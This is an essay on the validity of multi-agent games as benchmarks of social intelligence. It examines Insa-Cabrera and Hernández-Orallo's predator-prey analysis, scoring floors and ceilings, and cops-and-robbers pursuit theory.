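# Whether multi-agent games still measure social intelligence when the players are highly capable

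## What a multi-agent benchmark measures, and what validity means

In a multi-agent benchmark, an AI system plays a game with other agents and is scored on the result. The other agents may be opponents, teammates or both, and may be simple scripts, people or other AI systems. Researchers use these games to measure social intelligence, which we can define for now as the ability to do well among others. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) tested ten language models on 22 games, from the prisoner's dilemma to Werewolves, in which a few players hide their allegiance from the rest. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a live arena of the same kind. The argument for such arenas is that a player has to keep revising its beliefs about others while they reason about it.

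Predator-prey, also known as the pursuit game, is a small example. A prey and three predators start in the corners of a four-by-four grid with some cells walled off, and they move one cell at a time. The prey wins if it completes six moves without being caught. If we are testing the program that plays the prey and the prey escapes, the program may have predicted where the predators would go, or the predators may have been moving at random. The same program may lose every time against three predators that coordinate, so its score depends as much on the predators as on the program itself.

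In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2018, first circulated in 2014), Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo analysed this version of the game and concluded that it measures social intelligence only up to a certain level of skill. Whether they were right, and whether their conclusion applies to other games and to today's much stronger players, depends first on how one defines social intelligence and what one requires of a measurement.

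### Social intelligence as performance

Discussions of social intelligence in psychology usually start with *Intelligence and Its Uses* (Thorndike, 1920), a magazine article that divides intelligence into mechanical, abstract and social kinds. It defines social intelligence as the ability to understand and manage people, "to act wisely in human relations". Thorndike remarked that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of it. He also doubted that photographs of faces could be used to test it, since most of the ability shows only in a real situation with real people to respond to.

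Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, list several later definitions, among them Moss and Hunt's "ability to get along with others" from 1927 and Vernon's from 1933, which adds insight into the moods and personality of strangers. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo object that none of the definitions leads to a measuring procedure, because each relies on words, such as "wisely" and "get along", that also need defining. They also want a definition that fits animals and machines as well as people. They therefore define social intelligence by results, as an agent's performance over a wide range of environments in which it interacts with other agents. Social intelligence in this performance sense has a competitive side, where other agents are after the same rewards, and a cooperative side, where they share them.

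The performance sense of social intelligence leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by the term. Generosity, openness and extroversion count only so far as they improve results, so a very sociable agent with poor results does not qualify. This departs sharply from Moss and Hunt, but less so from Thorndike, who thought that a successful politician would commonly have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man. The definition ties social intelligence directly to a score, but it also makes social intelligence relative, because nobody can state an agent's performance among others without specifying the others.

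### Slots, teams and line-ups

Noughts and crosses can illustrate the vocabulary. The environment is the game's rules and board, without any players. It has two slots, the places that agents can fill. A line-up assigns an agent to every slot, so swapping which of two programs moves first makes a different line-up. A line-up may also use one program in both slots, which is called self-play. The evaluated agent is the one whose ability the test is meant to measure. The population is the set of other agents from which the tester fills the remaining slots.

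A reward is the number an agent receives at each step, such as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw or an unfinished game. Noughts and crosses with these rewards is a zero-sum game because the players' rewards always add up to zero. Slots that always receive the same reward form a team. Noughts and crosses has two teams of one, and predator-prey has a team of one and a team of three. Predator-prey is not strictly zero-sum, because the prey loses 6 points when each of the three predators gains 6, but the two sides' interests are just as opposed. The rules fix the teams, whereas players can make and break alliances during a game.

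In equilibrium play, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. For example, two players who never make a mistake at noughts and crosses will always draw, and neither can do better while the other keeps the same strategy. Such play is safe, but against a beginner, a player who sets traps may win more often than one who only avoids losing.

### The definition in numbers

With these terms Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo can write social intelligence as a formula. Take an evaluated agent and put it in a fixed slot of some environment. Fill the other slots in every possible way from the population, note the agent's average reward with each filling, and take the weighted sum of those averages. Do the same for every environment and add up again, with a weight for each environment. This is their Definition 7, here with slightly shortened symbols:

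Υᵢ(π) = Σ w(μ) · Σ w(ℓ) · Rᵢ(μ[ℓ ← π])

The evaluated agent is π and its slot is i. The first sum runs over the environments μ, and the second runs over the line-up patterns ℓ, which are line-ups with slot i empty. μ[ℓ ← π] is the environment with π in that slot, and Rᵢ is π's expected average reward there. If the weights w add up to 1 in each sum, as the two authors suggest for convenience, the result lies in the same range as the rewards. Definition 8 also sums over the slots, which matters in a game like predator-prey, where the slots have very different roles. In the doctoral thesis *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence*, Insa Cabrera (2016) kept this approach and tried it on programs that learn from rewards.

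An example with invented numbers shows how much work the weights do. There are two environments, noughts and crosses and a chase in which the evaluated agent is a prey with a single pursuer, and each has weight 0.5. The population has two members, a novice and an expert. Since only one slot is left to fill, the weight of a line-up pattern is simply the weight of an opponent. Two agents, A and B, take the test:

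| Average reward (invented) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses, against the novice | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Noughts and crosses, against the expert | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chase, against the novice | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chase, against the expert | −0.8 | −0.2 |

Let the novice and the expert each have weight 0.5. Agent A's result at noughts and crosses is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.0 = 0.40, and in the chase it is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.10. Its social intelligence is then 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × (−0.10) = 0.15. The same sum for Agent B comes to 0.10. Now change the weights of the two opponents and nothing else:

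| Weight of novice and expert | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | −0.29 | −0.06 |

Agent A is good at exploiting weak play but does badly against a strong pursuer, so it leads when novices are common and trails when experts are. The two agents tie when the novice's weight is three sevenths. Neither agent changes from row to row.

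The weights of the environments matter in the same way. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that came last overall among their ten models, ranked first in three of the games, including a bluffing game about getting goods past an inspector. A benchmark with only those three games would have put it at the top.

The formula does not favour any particular set of weights, so the tester has to choose them. The choice looks circular, because filling a test with socially intelligent agents requires knowing how socially intelligent they are, and that takes a test. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Identifying Social Skills*, thinks the circle can be turned into a recursion over successive populations, somewhat as in evolution. The choice of method affects everything the score can mean.

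### Validity, reliability and discrimination

Validity is the degree to which a test measures all of the ability its makers want it to measure and nothing else. The term comes from psychological testing, where the attribute a test is meant to measure is called the construct. A test can fail in two ways, which the psychologist Samuel Messick described in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test is too narrow and omits part of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance occurs when it is too broad and the scores also vary with something else. Messick thought every assessment had both problems.

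A social test can be too narrow, most obviously when it uses a single game with a small population. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo give the example of chess against current players, at which the specialised program Deep Blue scored well despite being useless for anything else. A test that is too broad also measures other abilities. Weis and Süß report that scores on the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, an early paper-and-pencil battery, correlated up to 0.70 with verbal intelligence and showed no evidence of agreement with other measures of social intelligence. Adding more players to a game does not guarantee that it tests social ability. If two agents each solved a separate maze and received the average of their results, their rewards would depend on each other even though the agents never interacted.

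Testers look for such failures by comparing scores across tests. A test's scores should agree with scores from other tests of the same attribute (convergent validity), but not too closely with scores from tests of different attributes (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to fifty-six AI benchmarks. He et al. made similar comparisons for their own games. Ratings in the hidden-role games correlated at 0.90 and 0.87 with two question sets about what other people know and believe, which supports convergent validity. But they also correlated at 0.81 and 0.76 with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. With only ten models, the difference between these pairs of correlations is weak evidence that the games isolate a social ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found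 that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of validity.

Validity is a property of the meaning people attach to test scores, not of the test itself. Messick insisted on this, and held that whether a meaning carries over from one group of test-takers to another is an empirical question. The chapter *Validity* in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a reference work for test developers, takes the same position. It lists material too far above or below the intended level among the things that can distort a reading test. The claim "predator-prey is a valid test" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which agents are being evaluated, which population they play with, and what the test is supposed to measure. The same game could be good at telling beginners apart but bad at telling experts apart.

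Reliability is separate from validity. A test is reliable if its score is close to the value the definition would give if the tester could play every line-up indefinitely. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo measure the error as the average squared difference between the two, which splits into bias and variance. Scores are biased if the definition weights novices and experts equally but the tester mostly draws novices and doesn't correct for it. Scores have high variance if the tester plays too few games. For example, a small difference in the opening moves can reverse the outcome of a single round of predator-prey, but playing many rounds removes this problem. He et al. ran 4,588 games and found their rankings stable at that number. However, playing more games would not make a test of general reasoning measure social intelligence.

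Discrimination is the degree to which a test gives different scores to agents that differ. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo distinguish a fine form, which compares two agents' scores in each line-up, from a coarse form, which compares their totals. In the invented example, agents A and B have the same total when the novice's weight is three sevenths, even though A's score differs from B's against both opponents in the chase. Discrimination does not guarantee validity either, because a test can separate agents sharply by an ability it isn't meant to measure.

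A benchmark cannot discriminate between agents at a ceiling, where all of them get the best score, or at a floor, where all get the worst. For example, the prey role is at its floor if the predators catch every agent entered as prey. Thorndike noticed the problem in written tests. The items may be too easy for a highly intelligent person, and the score may then reflect how fast the person thinks instead of the full power of their thinking. His remark suggests why a ceiling can also damage validity. Equal scores at the ceiling show only that each agent is at least that good. They mislead when someone reads them as equal ability, or when testers break ties by a difference, such as speed, that the test was not meant to measure.

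### A stronger agent or a stronger population

In the invented example, Agent A's score rose from 0.15 to 0.59 because novices became more common, but an improvement in Agent A could have produced the same rise. People who ask whether a game still works with highly capable players may mean a stronger evaluated agent, which is a new π in the formula, or a stronger population, which is a new set of line-up patterns or weights. If the population stays fixed, an evaluated agent that gets better at the game collects more reward until it reaches a ceiling. Stronger opponents push an unchanged agent's score down towards a floor, while stronger teammates usually raise it.

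Some benchmarks separate the agents under test from the other players by design. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes test scenarios in which a background population fills some of the slots and the agents under test fill the rest. The agents under test therefore face the background players as part of the environment. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) uses background players that the agents under test never met in training, and leaves the background players' rewards out of the score. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies the same separation to language models.

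A cruder way to keep the population fixed is to have every model play the same opponent. Among the earlier benchmarks that He and colleagues compare, one uses scripted bots as the opponent, another GPT-3.5 and a third GPT-4. Scores on such a benchmark remain comparable from year to year, but the models now being tested are far stronger than those opponents, so scores may reach a ceiling.

The two changes happen together when evaluated agents play one another. He et al. chose this arrangement, in which each of ten models plays the other nine but never itself, because a model's score depends on whom it plays. If one developer replaces its entry with a stronger model, the other nine models' scores may drop even though those models haven't changed. If all ten developers do so, the evaluated agents and their opponents improve together.

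Self-play is the most extreme case. In one kind of Melting Pot scenario, there are no background players and the policy under test fills every slot. If one program plays the prey and all three predators in the predator-prey game, improving it makes the prey harder to catch but also makes the predators a better team, so the prey's score may rise, fall or stay the same.

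## The predator-prey argument that validity stops at a level of skill

### The board and the rules

Researchers have used pursuit games to study cooperation between programs since the 1980s, usually evaluating an agent that plays one of the predators. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo chose a version small enough to analyse each of its four slots separately, and let the evaluated agent fill any of them, including the prey's.

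On the four-by-four board, the prey starts in the upper left corner and the predators in the other three. At each step all four agents choose Up, Right, Down or Left, and an agent that runs into a blocked cell or the edge stays where it is. Every cell is next to the edge or a blocked cell, so an agent can always stand still by choosing that direction. Every agent sees the whole board and has to guess only what the others will do next. A predator catches the prey by sharing a cell with it.

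Rewards come only at the sixth and last step, when each agent on the winning side receives 6 and each agent on the losing side −6. Averaged over all steps, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A prey caught at the first step gets the same −1 as one caught at the last. Each line-up produces the same result every time unless an agent plays at random, in which case a program can win some episodes and lose others, and its expected reward can lie between −1 and 1.

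### What the computed ranges mean

*Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2015) proposes a set of properties for checking whether a testbed is suitable for measuring social intelligence. The longer 2014 analysis calculated such properties for predator-prey, giving every slot and every line-up equal weight. The values depend on who is playing, so the analysis gives them as ranges. The table shows the range over all possible populations and evaluated agents, then the range with the worst population, which lowers the maximum as far as possible, and the range with the best population, which raises the minimum as far as possible. Unlabelled values are propositions in the paper's appendix.

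| Measure | Any population | Worst population | Best population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action dependency (does the evaluated agent act differently with different others?) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Reward dependency (does its reward differ with different others?) | 0 to 1 (the 1 is a conjecture) | 0 | 13/28 (approximation) to 1 (conjecture) |
| Fine discrimination (do two evaluated agents get different rewards in the same line-up?) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
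| Strict grading (can we rank the evaluated agents without ties?) | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/4 (approximation) | 1/4 (approximation) to 1/2 |
| Partial grading (can we rank them if ties are allowed?) | 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 to 3/4 (approximation) | 3/4 (approximation) to 1 |
| Competitive anticipation (does the agent do better against purposeful opponents than random ones?) | −1 to 1/2 | not calculated | not calculated |
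| Cooperative anticipation (do two teammates do better together than with random partners?) | −1 to 1 | not calculated | not calculated |

The best population for one measure may not be the best for another, so a tester may be unable to get all the values in the last column with a single population.

The figure of 13/28 comes from counting how often two line-ups give the evaluated agent different results. The other players come from a population of two programs, one that always tries to win and one that always tries to lose. The evaluated agent works towards a capture in every slot, so it hunts as a predator and gives itself up as prey. The two programs can fill the other three slots in eight ways, which makes 28 pairs of line-up patterns. In the prey's slot, the evaluated agent survives only if all three predators are trying to lose, so one pattern differs from the other seven and 7 of the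 28 pairs give different results. In each predator slot, the predators succeed in five patterns and fail in three, so 5 × 3 = 15 pairs differ. The average over the four slots is (7/28 + 3 × 15/28) / 4 = 13/28, or about 0.46. Even an agent chosen to keep results similar across line-ups gets different results in nearly half of the comparisons. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call this a lower approximation, and they do not prove that no other choice of agents would give a more extreme value.

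The upper value of 1 is a plausible conjecture. The argument for it considers an agent that moves at random, among others that move at random or stand still. Because the obstacles are not symmetrical, a random predator should have a different chance of a capture from each corner, so every line-up should give a slightly different expected reward.

The paper states as a proposition that reward dependency is exactly 0 for a population of two identical programs that always move Down. This is unsurprising, because an agent cannot get different results from different opponents if they behave the same. Reward dependency drops to 0 in this way in all five games the paper analyses, from matching pennies to robot football. The result is a reason to avoid populations without variety, but it has nothing to do with skill.

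The 0 for discrimination does involve skill. Here the population is a single program that always works towards a capture, so the result is the same whatever the evaluated agent does. If the agent is the prey, it faces three coordinated hunters, and the proof relies on a lemma that such hunters always catch the prey. If it is a predator, the other two predators hunt and the prey gives itself up.

No population can guarantee any discrimination, because somebody could enter the same program twice under two names. Yet discrimination reaches its maximum of 1 with a population of agents that never move. A prey that also stands still is then safe, while a prey that wanders at random may walk into a predator. The measure counts any difference in expected reward as 1, whatever its size or cause. A score of 1 against motionless opponents therefore doesn't show that the game measures social intelligence.

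The grading values have a simpler explanation. The calculation places evaluated agents in pairs of slots and compares their rewards. Six of the twelve ordered pairs consist of two predators, who always receive the same reward. No strict ranking is possible in those six, so strict grading cannot exceed 1/2. Partial grading counts ties as successes, so it cannot fall below 1/2. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe the partial-grading ranges as really good and conclude that the game is good at classifying agents. I would put less weight on those ranges, because partial grading would reach its maximum of 1 even if every comparison ended in a tie.

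Competitive anticipation has a maximum of 1/2 because, according to the paper, only the predators benefit. A predator can do better against a prey that moves with a purpose than against one that moves at random, but a prey gains nothing when its pursuers have a purpose. A benefit of 1 for one side and 0 for the other averages to 1/2. The minimum is −1 because both sides can suffer. The measure compares two kinds of opponent and doesn't test whether a prey that predicts its pursuers outlives one that doesn't, so prediction may still be useful to the prey. Cooperative anticipation covers its whole range because the predators' coordination can determine whether they capture the prey.

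### The argument in four steps

The verdict on validity takes up one paragraph of the paper, after the calculations. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. A test is informative at some level of ability only if scores vary with ability at that level.
2. Three predators that coordinate well always catch the prey.
3. Once the players are that good, the evaluated agent's ability no longer affects the result.
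4. So the game cannot measure social intelligence above that level.

The requirement that scores vary with ability is hard to dispute. It is stricter than discrimination, as the motionless population shows, because differences in score must also follow the ability being measured.

The claim that coordinated predators always win is a result about this board, with its particular obstacles, starting corners and six steps. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out that versions with, for example, a faster prey or a different number of predators could have different properties. The count behind 13/28 is also based on the assumption that all three predators are needed, so a prey that tries to escape succeeds whenever even one of them isn't hunting. A population with two excellent predators and one hopeless one is therefore not strong enough for the argument to apply.

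Most of the difficulty is in the third step. "The players" could mean the population or the evaluated agent, and the step works differently for prey than for predators.

To support this step, the paper cites the worst-case range for reward dependency, where results also stop varying. That is the wrong comparison, because the 0 there comes from two identical programs that always move Down. The 0 for discrimination is a closer match for the argument, but only its calculation for the prey's slot involves a strong opposing team.

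### A floor for the prey and a ceiling for the predators

Against expert predators, the weakest and the strongest evaluated prey both get the floor score of −1, so the game doesn't measure the prey's ability at any skill level.

Changing the population can remove the floor without changing the rules. The two-member population from the 13/28 calculation has one program that tries to win and one that tries to lose. In that population, a prey that tries to escape fails only when all three predators try to win, which is one of the eight line-up patterns, so its average reward is (7 − 1) / 8 = 0.75. A prey that gives itself up survives in only one pattern, so its average is −0.75. These two preys are extreme cases, so the calculation does not show that the game could rank two good ones.

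For an evaluated predator, the same count gives a less obvious picture. Its two teammates and the prey can come from the population in eight ways:

| Prey | The two teammates | Number of patterns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives itself up | At least one hunts | 3 | Capture, whatever the evaluated predator does |
| Gives itself up | Neither hunts | 1 | Depends on the evaluated predator |
| Tries to escape | At least one does not hunt | 3 | Escape, whatever the evaluated predator does |
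| Tries to escape | Both hunt | 1 | Depends on the evaluated predator |

In the last row, where everybody else is strong, the evaluated predator decides the outcome, whereas a strong population makes an evaluated prey irrelevant. A ceiling on the score limits the measurement instead. Once a predator can reliably do its part of the capture, it scores 1, and a better predator cannot score more.

Suppose the population consists entirely of experts, who hunt well as predators and evade well as prey, and we average the evaluated agent's reward over the four slots, one for prey and three for predators. An expert scores −1 as the prey and 1 in each predator slot, so its average is (−1 + 3) / 4 = 0.5. An agent that never manages its part of the hunt scores −1 in every slot. An agent that manages it in eight episodes out of ten averages 0.6 as a predator and (−1 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.2 overall. The test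 separates these three agents, but it gives the same score of 0.5 to every agent that always does its part.

The argument's conclusion therefore holds for this arrangement, but for different reasons in different slots. Only the predator slots provide information about the evaluated agent, and they stop doing so as it becomes strong. The prey slot always scores −1 because the population is strong. A tester who saw only the total score could not tell which of these had happened. Changing the population would help with the constant prey score, but testing a predator that already catches every prey requires a harder prey or a harder board.

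### Pac-Man and robot football

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo reach a similar conclusion about Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player's character eats pills in a maze while up to four ghosts chase it. Certain pills briefly reverse the roles, letting the character eat the ghosts. The evaluated agent plays the character, so it is mostly prey. Four ghosts that cooperate coherently can catch it too easily, which makes its efforts useless. They judge the game somewhat valid at lower levels of social intelligence, if the tester chooses the ghosts wisely, but not valid at high levels.

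The claim about Pac-Man has less support than the one about predator-prey. Pac-Man is too complicated for the same calculations, so all the paper's values for it are estimates, and for the grading measures the paper simply assumes that the two games are similar. A difference in scoring also weakens the parallel. In predator-prey, a prey that is bound to be caught gets −1 however well it plays, but in Pac-Man players collect points as they go, so two players that the ghosts always catch can still get different scores if one eats more pills first. Strong ghosts would bring the scores closer together but would not necessarily make them equal.

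The player has no obvious ceiling either, since it can keep passing levels and collecting points. The paper treats the resulting unbounded score as a defect, but such a score could help distinguish strong players, at least as long as the ghosts stay beatable.

RoboCup Soccer, a football competition between teams of robots, fails for another reason. In the version Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe, two teams of five play each other, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Better opponents score more easily and defend better, so the match becomes harder as the players improve. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo think this makes the game useful over a wide range of skill levels. Neither side has the built-in advantage that they find in predator-prey and Pac-Man.

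They still say it is not valid, because a player also needs non-social abilities, such as predicting where the ball will go after a kick. A robot may lose because it misjudged either its opponents or the ball, and the score doesn't show which. In Messick's terms, this is construct-irrelevant variance, whereas the limit in predator-prey is a form of construct underrepresentation.

None of the five games meets the paper's standard for validity. Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma are too narrow, with no cooperation within a team. Predator-prey and Pac-Man stop being valid above a certain level of skill, and football requires too many other abilities. The summary table marks all five with the same cross, so a reader who sees only the table could easily mistake the objection to predator-prey for a claim that it measures the wrong thing.

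### Whether a limited range is a fault of validity

One objection is that the argument shows that predator-prey has a limited range but gives no reason to call it invalid. A clinical thermometer that reads from 35 to 42 °C is no use for an oven, but it is still a valid measure of body temperature. Similarly, a game may separate poor predators from competent ones well even if it cannot separate competent ones from brilliant ones.

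The objection is right about the evaluated predator. A program's results in this game are good evidence that it can coordinate a capture with certain teammates against a certain prey, even if better programs exist. Validity depends on how a score is interpreted, so a tester can avoid the problem by claiming less. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo accept part of this. In the same paragraph as their verdict, they call the game a good environment for evaluating social intelligence, though only "until a certain level of intelligence".

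The comparison works less well for the prey. A prey that faces three expert predators always scores −1, like a thermometer that gives its lowest reading for every patient, so the game has no range in which it is valid. The tester can fix this by using weaker predators, but the valid range then depends on which predators the tester chooses. Unlike a thermometer's printed scale, a score of −1 doesn't show which predators the prey faced.

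Another reply depends on how validity is defined. If a valid test has to measure all of an ability, then a test that leaves out the upper levels falls short, just as a vocabulary test with only common words does not measure a whole vocabulary. This reply works against using predator-prey alone as a test of social intelligence in general, but not against using it as a test for beginners or as one game among many.

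The paper makes a stronger claim when it concludes that the game is "not valid for interesting levels of social intelligence", which implies that the levels a tester cares about are above the limit. Whether they are depends on the tester. They may well be below it in a study of how simple learning programs begin to cooperate, but they are probably above it for highly capable players. Four agents on sixteen cells have at most 16⁴ = 65,536 arrangements, and a computer can quickly search a game of that size over six steps. A program that controls all three predators can therefore work out a winning plan, if one exists, without much insight into other minds. Coordinating with unfamiliar teammates is harder, but once a program does it reliably, it too reaches the ceiling.

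Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo do not say how high the limit is. They give no scale of social intelligence on which to place it, and no criterion for "interesting". They list as an open problem the lack of a formula for the level of complexity that a test evaluates. They think this level should depend on the environment, the other agents and how the agents are arranged into teams, but they leave open how much each should count.

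The verdict of "not valid" is therefore an informal judgement. The paper describes validity in general as the one property on its list that no formal account can capture. It proves that discrimination disappears with at least one population, which is weaker than proving that it disappears with every strong population. For the predator slots, the proof also depends on a prey that cooperates in its own capture. Concluding from this that there is a limit on skill requires the reasoning about floors and ceilings, and concluding from that limit that the test is "not valid" requires deciding what the test is for.

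They also advise designers of new games to avoid environments with easy equilibria, where most intelligent agents will always perform the same actions and their results will hardly vary. This version of the argument extends beyond pursuit games and does not require one side to have an advantage. For example, draws between perfect players of noughts and crosses do not show how either player would cope with an opponent who makes mistakes.

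## What pursuit theory says about perfect players

The argument against predator-prey depends on the claim that three well-coordinated predators always catch the prey. Mathematicians have studied similar games since around 1980, mostly under the name cops and robbers, and can often prove who wins when nobody makes a mistake. Their results partly support this claim, but strong pursuers do not win on every board or under every set of rules.

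### Cops and robbers

The game takes place on a graph, a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. A grid becomes a graph if each cell is a node and edges join neighbouring cells. *The capture time of grids* (Mehrabian, 2010) gives the usual rules. The cops choose their starting nodes, and then the robber chooses one. In each round, every cop stays or moves to an adjacent node, and then the robber does the same. All the players can see each other. The cops win if one of them reaches the robber's node, and the robber wins by evading them forever. The cop number of a graph is the smallest number of cops that can guarantee a capture.

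One cop is enough on a path, where the nodes form a single row. The cop starts in the middle and walks towards the robber, who cannot get past and eventually runs out of nodes. On a path of five nodes this takes at most two rounds.

One cop can't catch a robber on a cycle of four or more nodes. The robber starts at least two steps from the cop and waits. Whenever the cop steps next to it, the robber moves one step away. The robber can follow this rule without predicting anything. A second cop coming from the other side would trap it, so the cop number of these cycles is two.

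Any two-by-two block of cells in a grid forms such a cycle, and a robber that stays on the block can evade a single cop. Two cops are enough to catch the robber on a rectangular grid of any size.

### Two cops on a four-by-four board

Mehrabian also proved that if both sides play perfectly, two cops need ⌊(m + n)/2⌋ − 1 rounds to capture the robber on a grid of m by n cells, where the brackets mean rounding down. On a two-by-two grid the formula gives one round, which is correct because two cops on different cells can reach every cell in one move. On a four-by-four grid it gives 8/2 − 1 = 3 rounds.

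Two rounds are too few on the larger board. Its opposite corners are six steps apart, so each cop's distances to two opposite corners add up to at least 6, and the total for both cops is at least 12. Mehrabian shows that if two cops can always win within t rounds, their distances to any one corner add up to at most 2t + 1, since one cop cannot finish the capture alone. The total for two corners is therefore at most 4t + 2. This limit is 10 for two rounds, which is less than the required 12, but it is 14 for three rounds, so the argument does not rule out three.

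The cops can win in three rounds by starting next to each other on two of the four central cells and moving as a pair. If the robber waits in a corner two rows away, they move one row closer, then one column closer, and catch it on the third move. If it moves along the edge, it comes within reach of one of them. Mehrabian's proof divides the robber's possible moves into five cases and gives a reply to each, so perfect cops need only a short list of rules.

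The predators in the 2014 game start in three of the corners and have six steps. On an open board where the players took turns, any two predators could win in that time without the third. Two that start at the ends of the same side can reach adjacent central cells in two moves and then need at most three more. Two that start in opposite corners need three moves to get into position, so they need at most six in total.

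However, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo write that if one of the three predators moves at random, the prey "will almost always survive". If they are right about their own board, the reason must lie in the differences between the two games:

| | Mehrabian's grid game | The 2014 game |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuers | Two | Three |
| Starting places | Chosen by the players | Fixed in the corners |
| Obstacles | None | Some blocked cells |
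| Moves | In turn | All at the same time |
| Time limit | None | Six steps |
| Coordination | One plan for both cops | Up to three separate programs |

### Obstacles and simultaneous moves

Obstacles can help either side. Blocking the four central cells would leave a ring of twelve, on which a robber can evade one cop but not two. If the obstacles left only corridors without loops, a single cop would win. The board is a planar graph wherever the obstacles are, meaning that it can be drawn without edges crossing. Aigner and Fromme proved in 1984 that three cops are enough on every connected planar graph. If the players took turns, three perfect predators would therefore eventually catch the prey on any connected board, though not necessarily within six steps.

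Simultaneous moves weaken the guarantee of capture. *Simultaneously Moving Cops and Robbers* (Konstantinidis and Kehagias, 2015) proves that the cop number stays the same when everybody moves at once. In the proof, a cop follows a strategy that wins when players take turns, guessing the robber's next move at random. If the strategy takes T rounds on a graph with n nodes, the probability that every guess is right is at least (1/n)^T. That may be tiny, but the cop can keep trying, so the robber's chance of escaping forever is zero. However, there may be no round by which capture is certain, which matters in a game that stops after six steps.

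A triangle is the simplest example. If the players take turns, the cop can reach either of the other nodes and wins on its first move. If they move together, each player's best strategy is to move at random to one of the other two nodes. Half the time they either land on the same node or swap places, which Konstantinidis and Kehagias also count as a capture. Capture takes two rounds on average, but the robber survives six rounds in one game out of 64, even though neither player makes a mistake. On a ten-node graph where a cop needs at most 7 rounds when players take turns, the average from one starting position is about 18.8 rounds when they move together.

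The swapping rule also affects how many predators it takes to guarantee a capture. A prey in the corner of an open board can stay there or move to either of two neighbouring cells. If a predator stands on each of those cells, both step into the corner, and a swap counts as a capture, the prey is caught whatever it does.

Under the 2014 rules, predators catch the prey only by sharing its cell. Two predators can therefore cover at most two of the prey's three options, so a prey that chooses at random escapes at least one time in three. A third predator can cover the remaining cell. This supports the idea that it takes all three predators to guarantee a capture, but it does not show that the prey nearly always survives against two.

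The theorems also assume perfect coordination. Konstantinidis and Kehagias have one player control all the cops, whereas predators controlled by separate programs have to arrive at a joint plan. The general theory therefore does not guarantee that three predators will catch the prey within six steps.

### How the board determines the winner

When players take turns and can see everything, one side can force a win from any given position. A computer can find out which side by working backwards. It first marks every position in which a cop has caught the robber. Then it marks the positions from which the cops can move to a marked position, and those in which every move by the robber leads to one. It repeats this step until it can mark no more positions. The robber can evade capture forever from any position that remains unmarked.

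Between perfect players, the board, the number of pursuers and the starting position determine the winner. If two perfect cops catch a perfect robber on a grid, they succeed because the grid's cop number is two, and an observer learns nothing about either side. A tester cannot balance the contest by changing the number of cops, because on an open four-by-four board one cop always fails and two always succeed.

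The result of a game is informative only when players can make mistakes, and then only about the side that should have won. Two cops can always catch a robber on a grid if they play correctly, so they must have played badly if the robber escapes. But a capture doesn't show whether the robber played badly, because even perfect play might not have prevented it.

The time to capture can still provide some information about the losing side. Rufus Isaacs, who founded the mathematical theory of pursuit, used "game of kind" for the question of who wins and "game of degree" for the question of how long it takes. *On Necessary and Sufficient Number of Cops* (2009) compares three ways for a robber to delay two cops who are certain to catch it. In each, the robber moves to the adjacent cell with the greatest total distance from the cops, but distance is measured differently. The paper compares them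 by the average number of moves before capture over a million random starting positions.

Scoring the 2014 game this way would give a doomed prey a reason to play well, but the scale would be short. On an open four-by-four board, a robber can last one, two or three rounds against two perfect cops that chose their starting cells. A twenty-by-twenty board would raise the maximum to 19 rounds, but every perfect robber would still get the same score.

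### The homicidal chauffeur and the fast robber

In the games so far, pursuers and evaders move at the same speed and can turn freely. Isaacs's 1951 homicidal chauffeur problem changes both. The driver of a car tries to run over a pedestrian on an open plane. The car is faster but cannot turn sharply, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) describes two questions about this game: whether the driver can guarantee a capture and, if so, how quickly.

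The pedestrian's best chance is to let the car come close and then step aside, inside the car's turning circle. A car that keeps turning as tightly as it can will circle the pedestrian without getting nearer, so the driver has to pull away and approach again. Whether the pedestrian can keep escaping this way depends on the two speeds, the size of the turning circle and how close the car must get to count as a hit. If the turning circle is wide enough, even a perfect driver of a faster car can fail. A designer can therefore change who wins by altering the car's steering, without making either player better at anticipating the other.

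A faster robber is harder to catch on a grid too. *Catching an infinitely fast robber on a grid* (2021) considers a robber that can travel any distance in one turn, as long as no cop is in its way. On an n-by-n grid, this robber can evade n − 2 cops. It could evade 18 cops on a 20-by-20 grid, where two cops are enough to catch a robber of normal speed.

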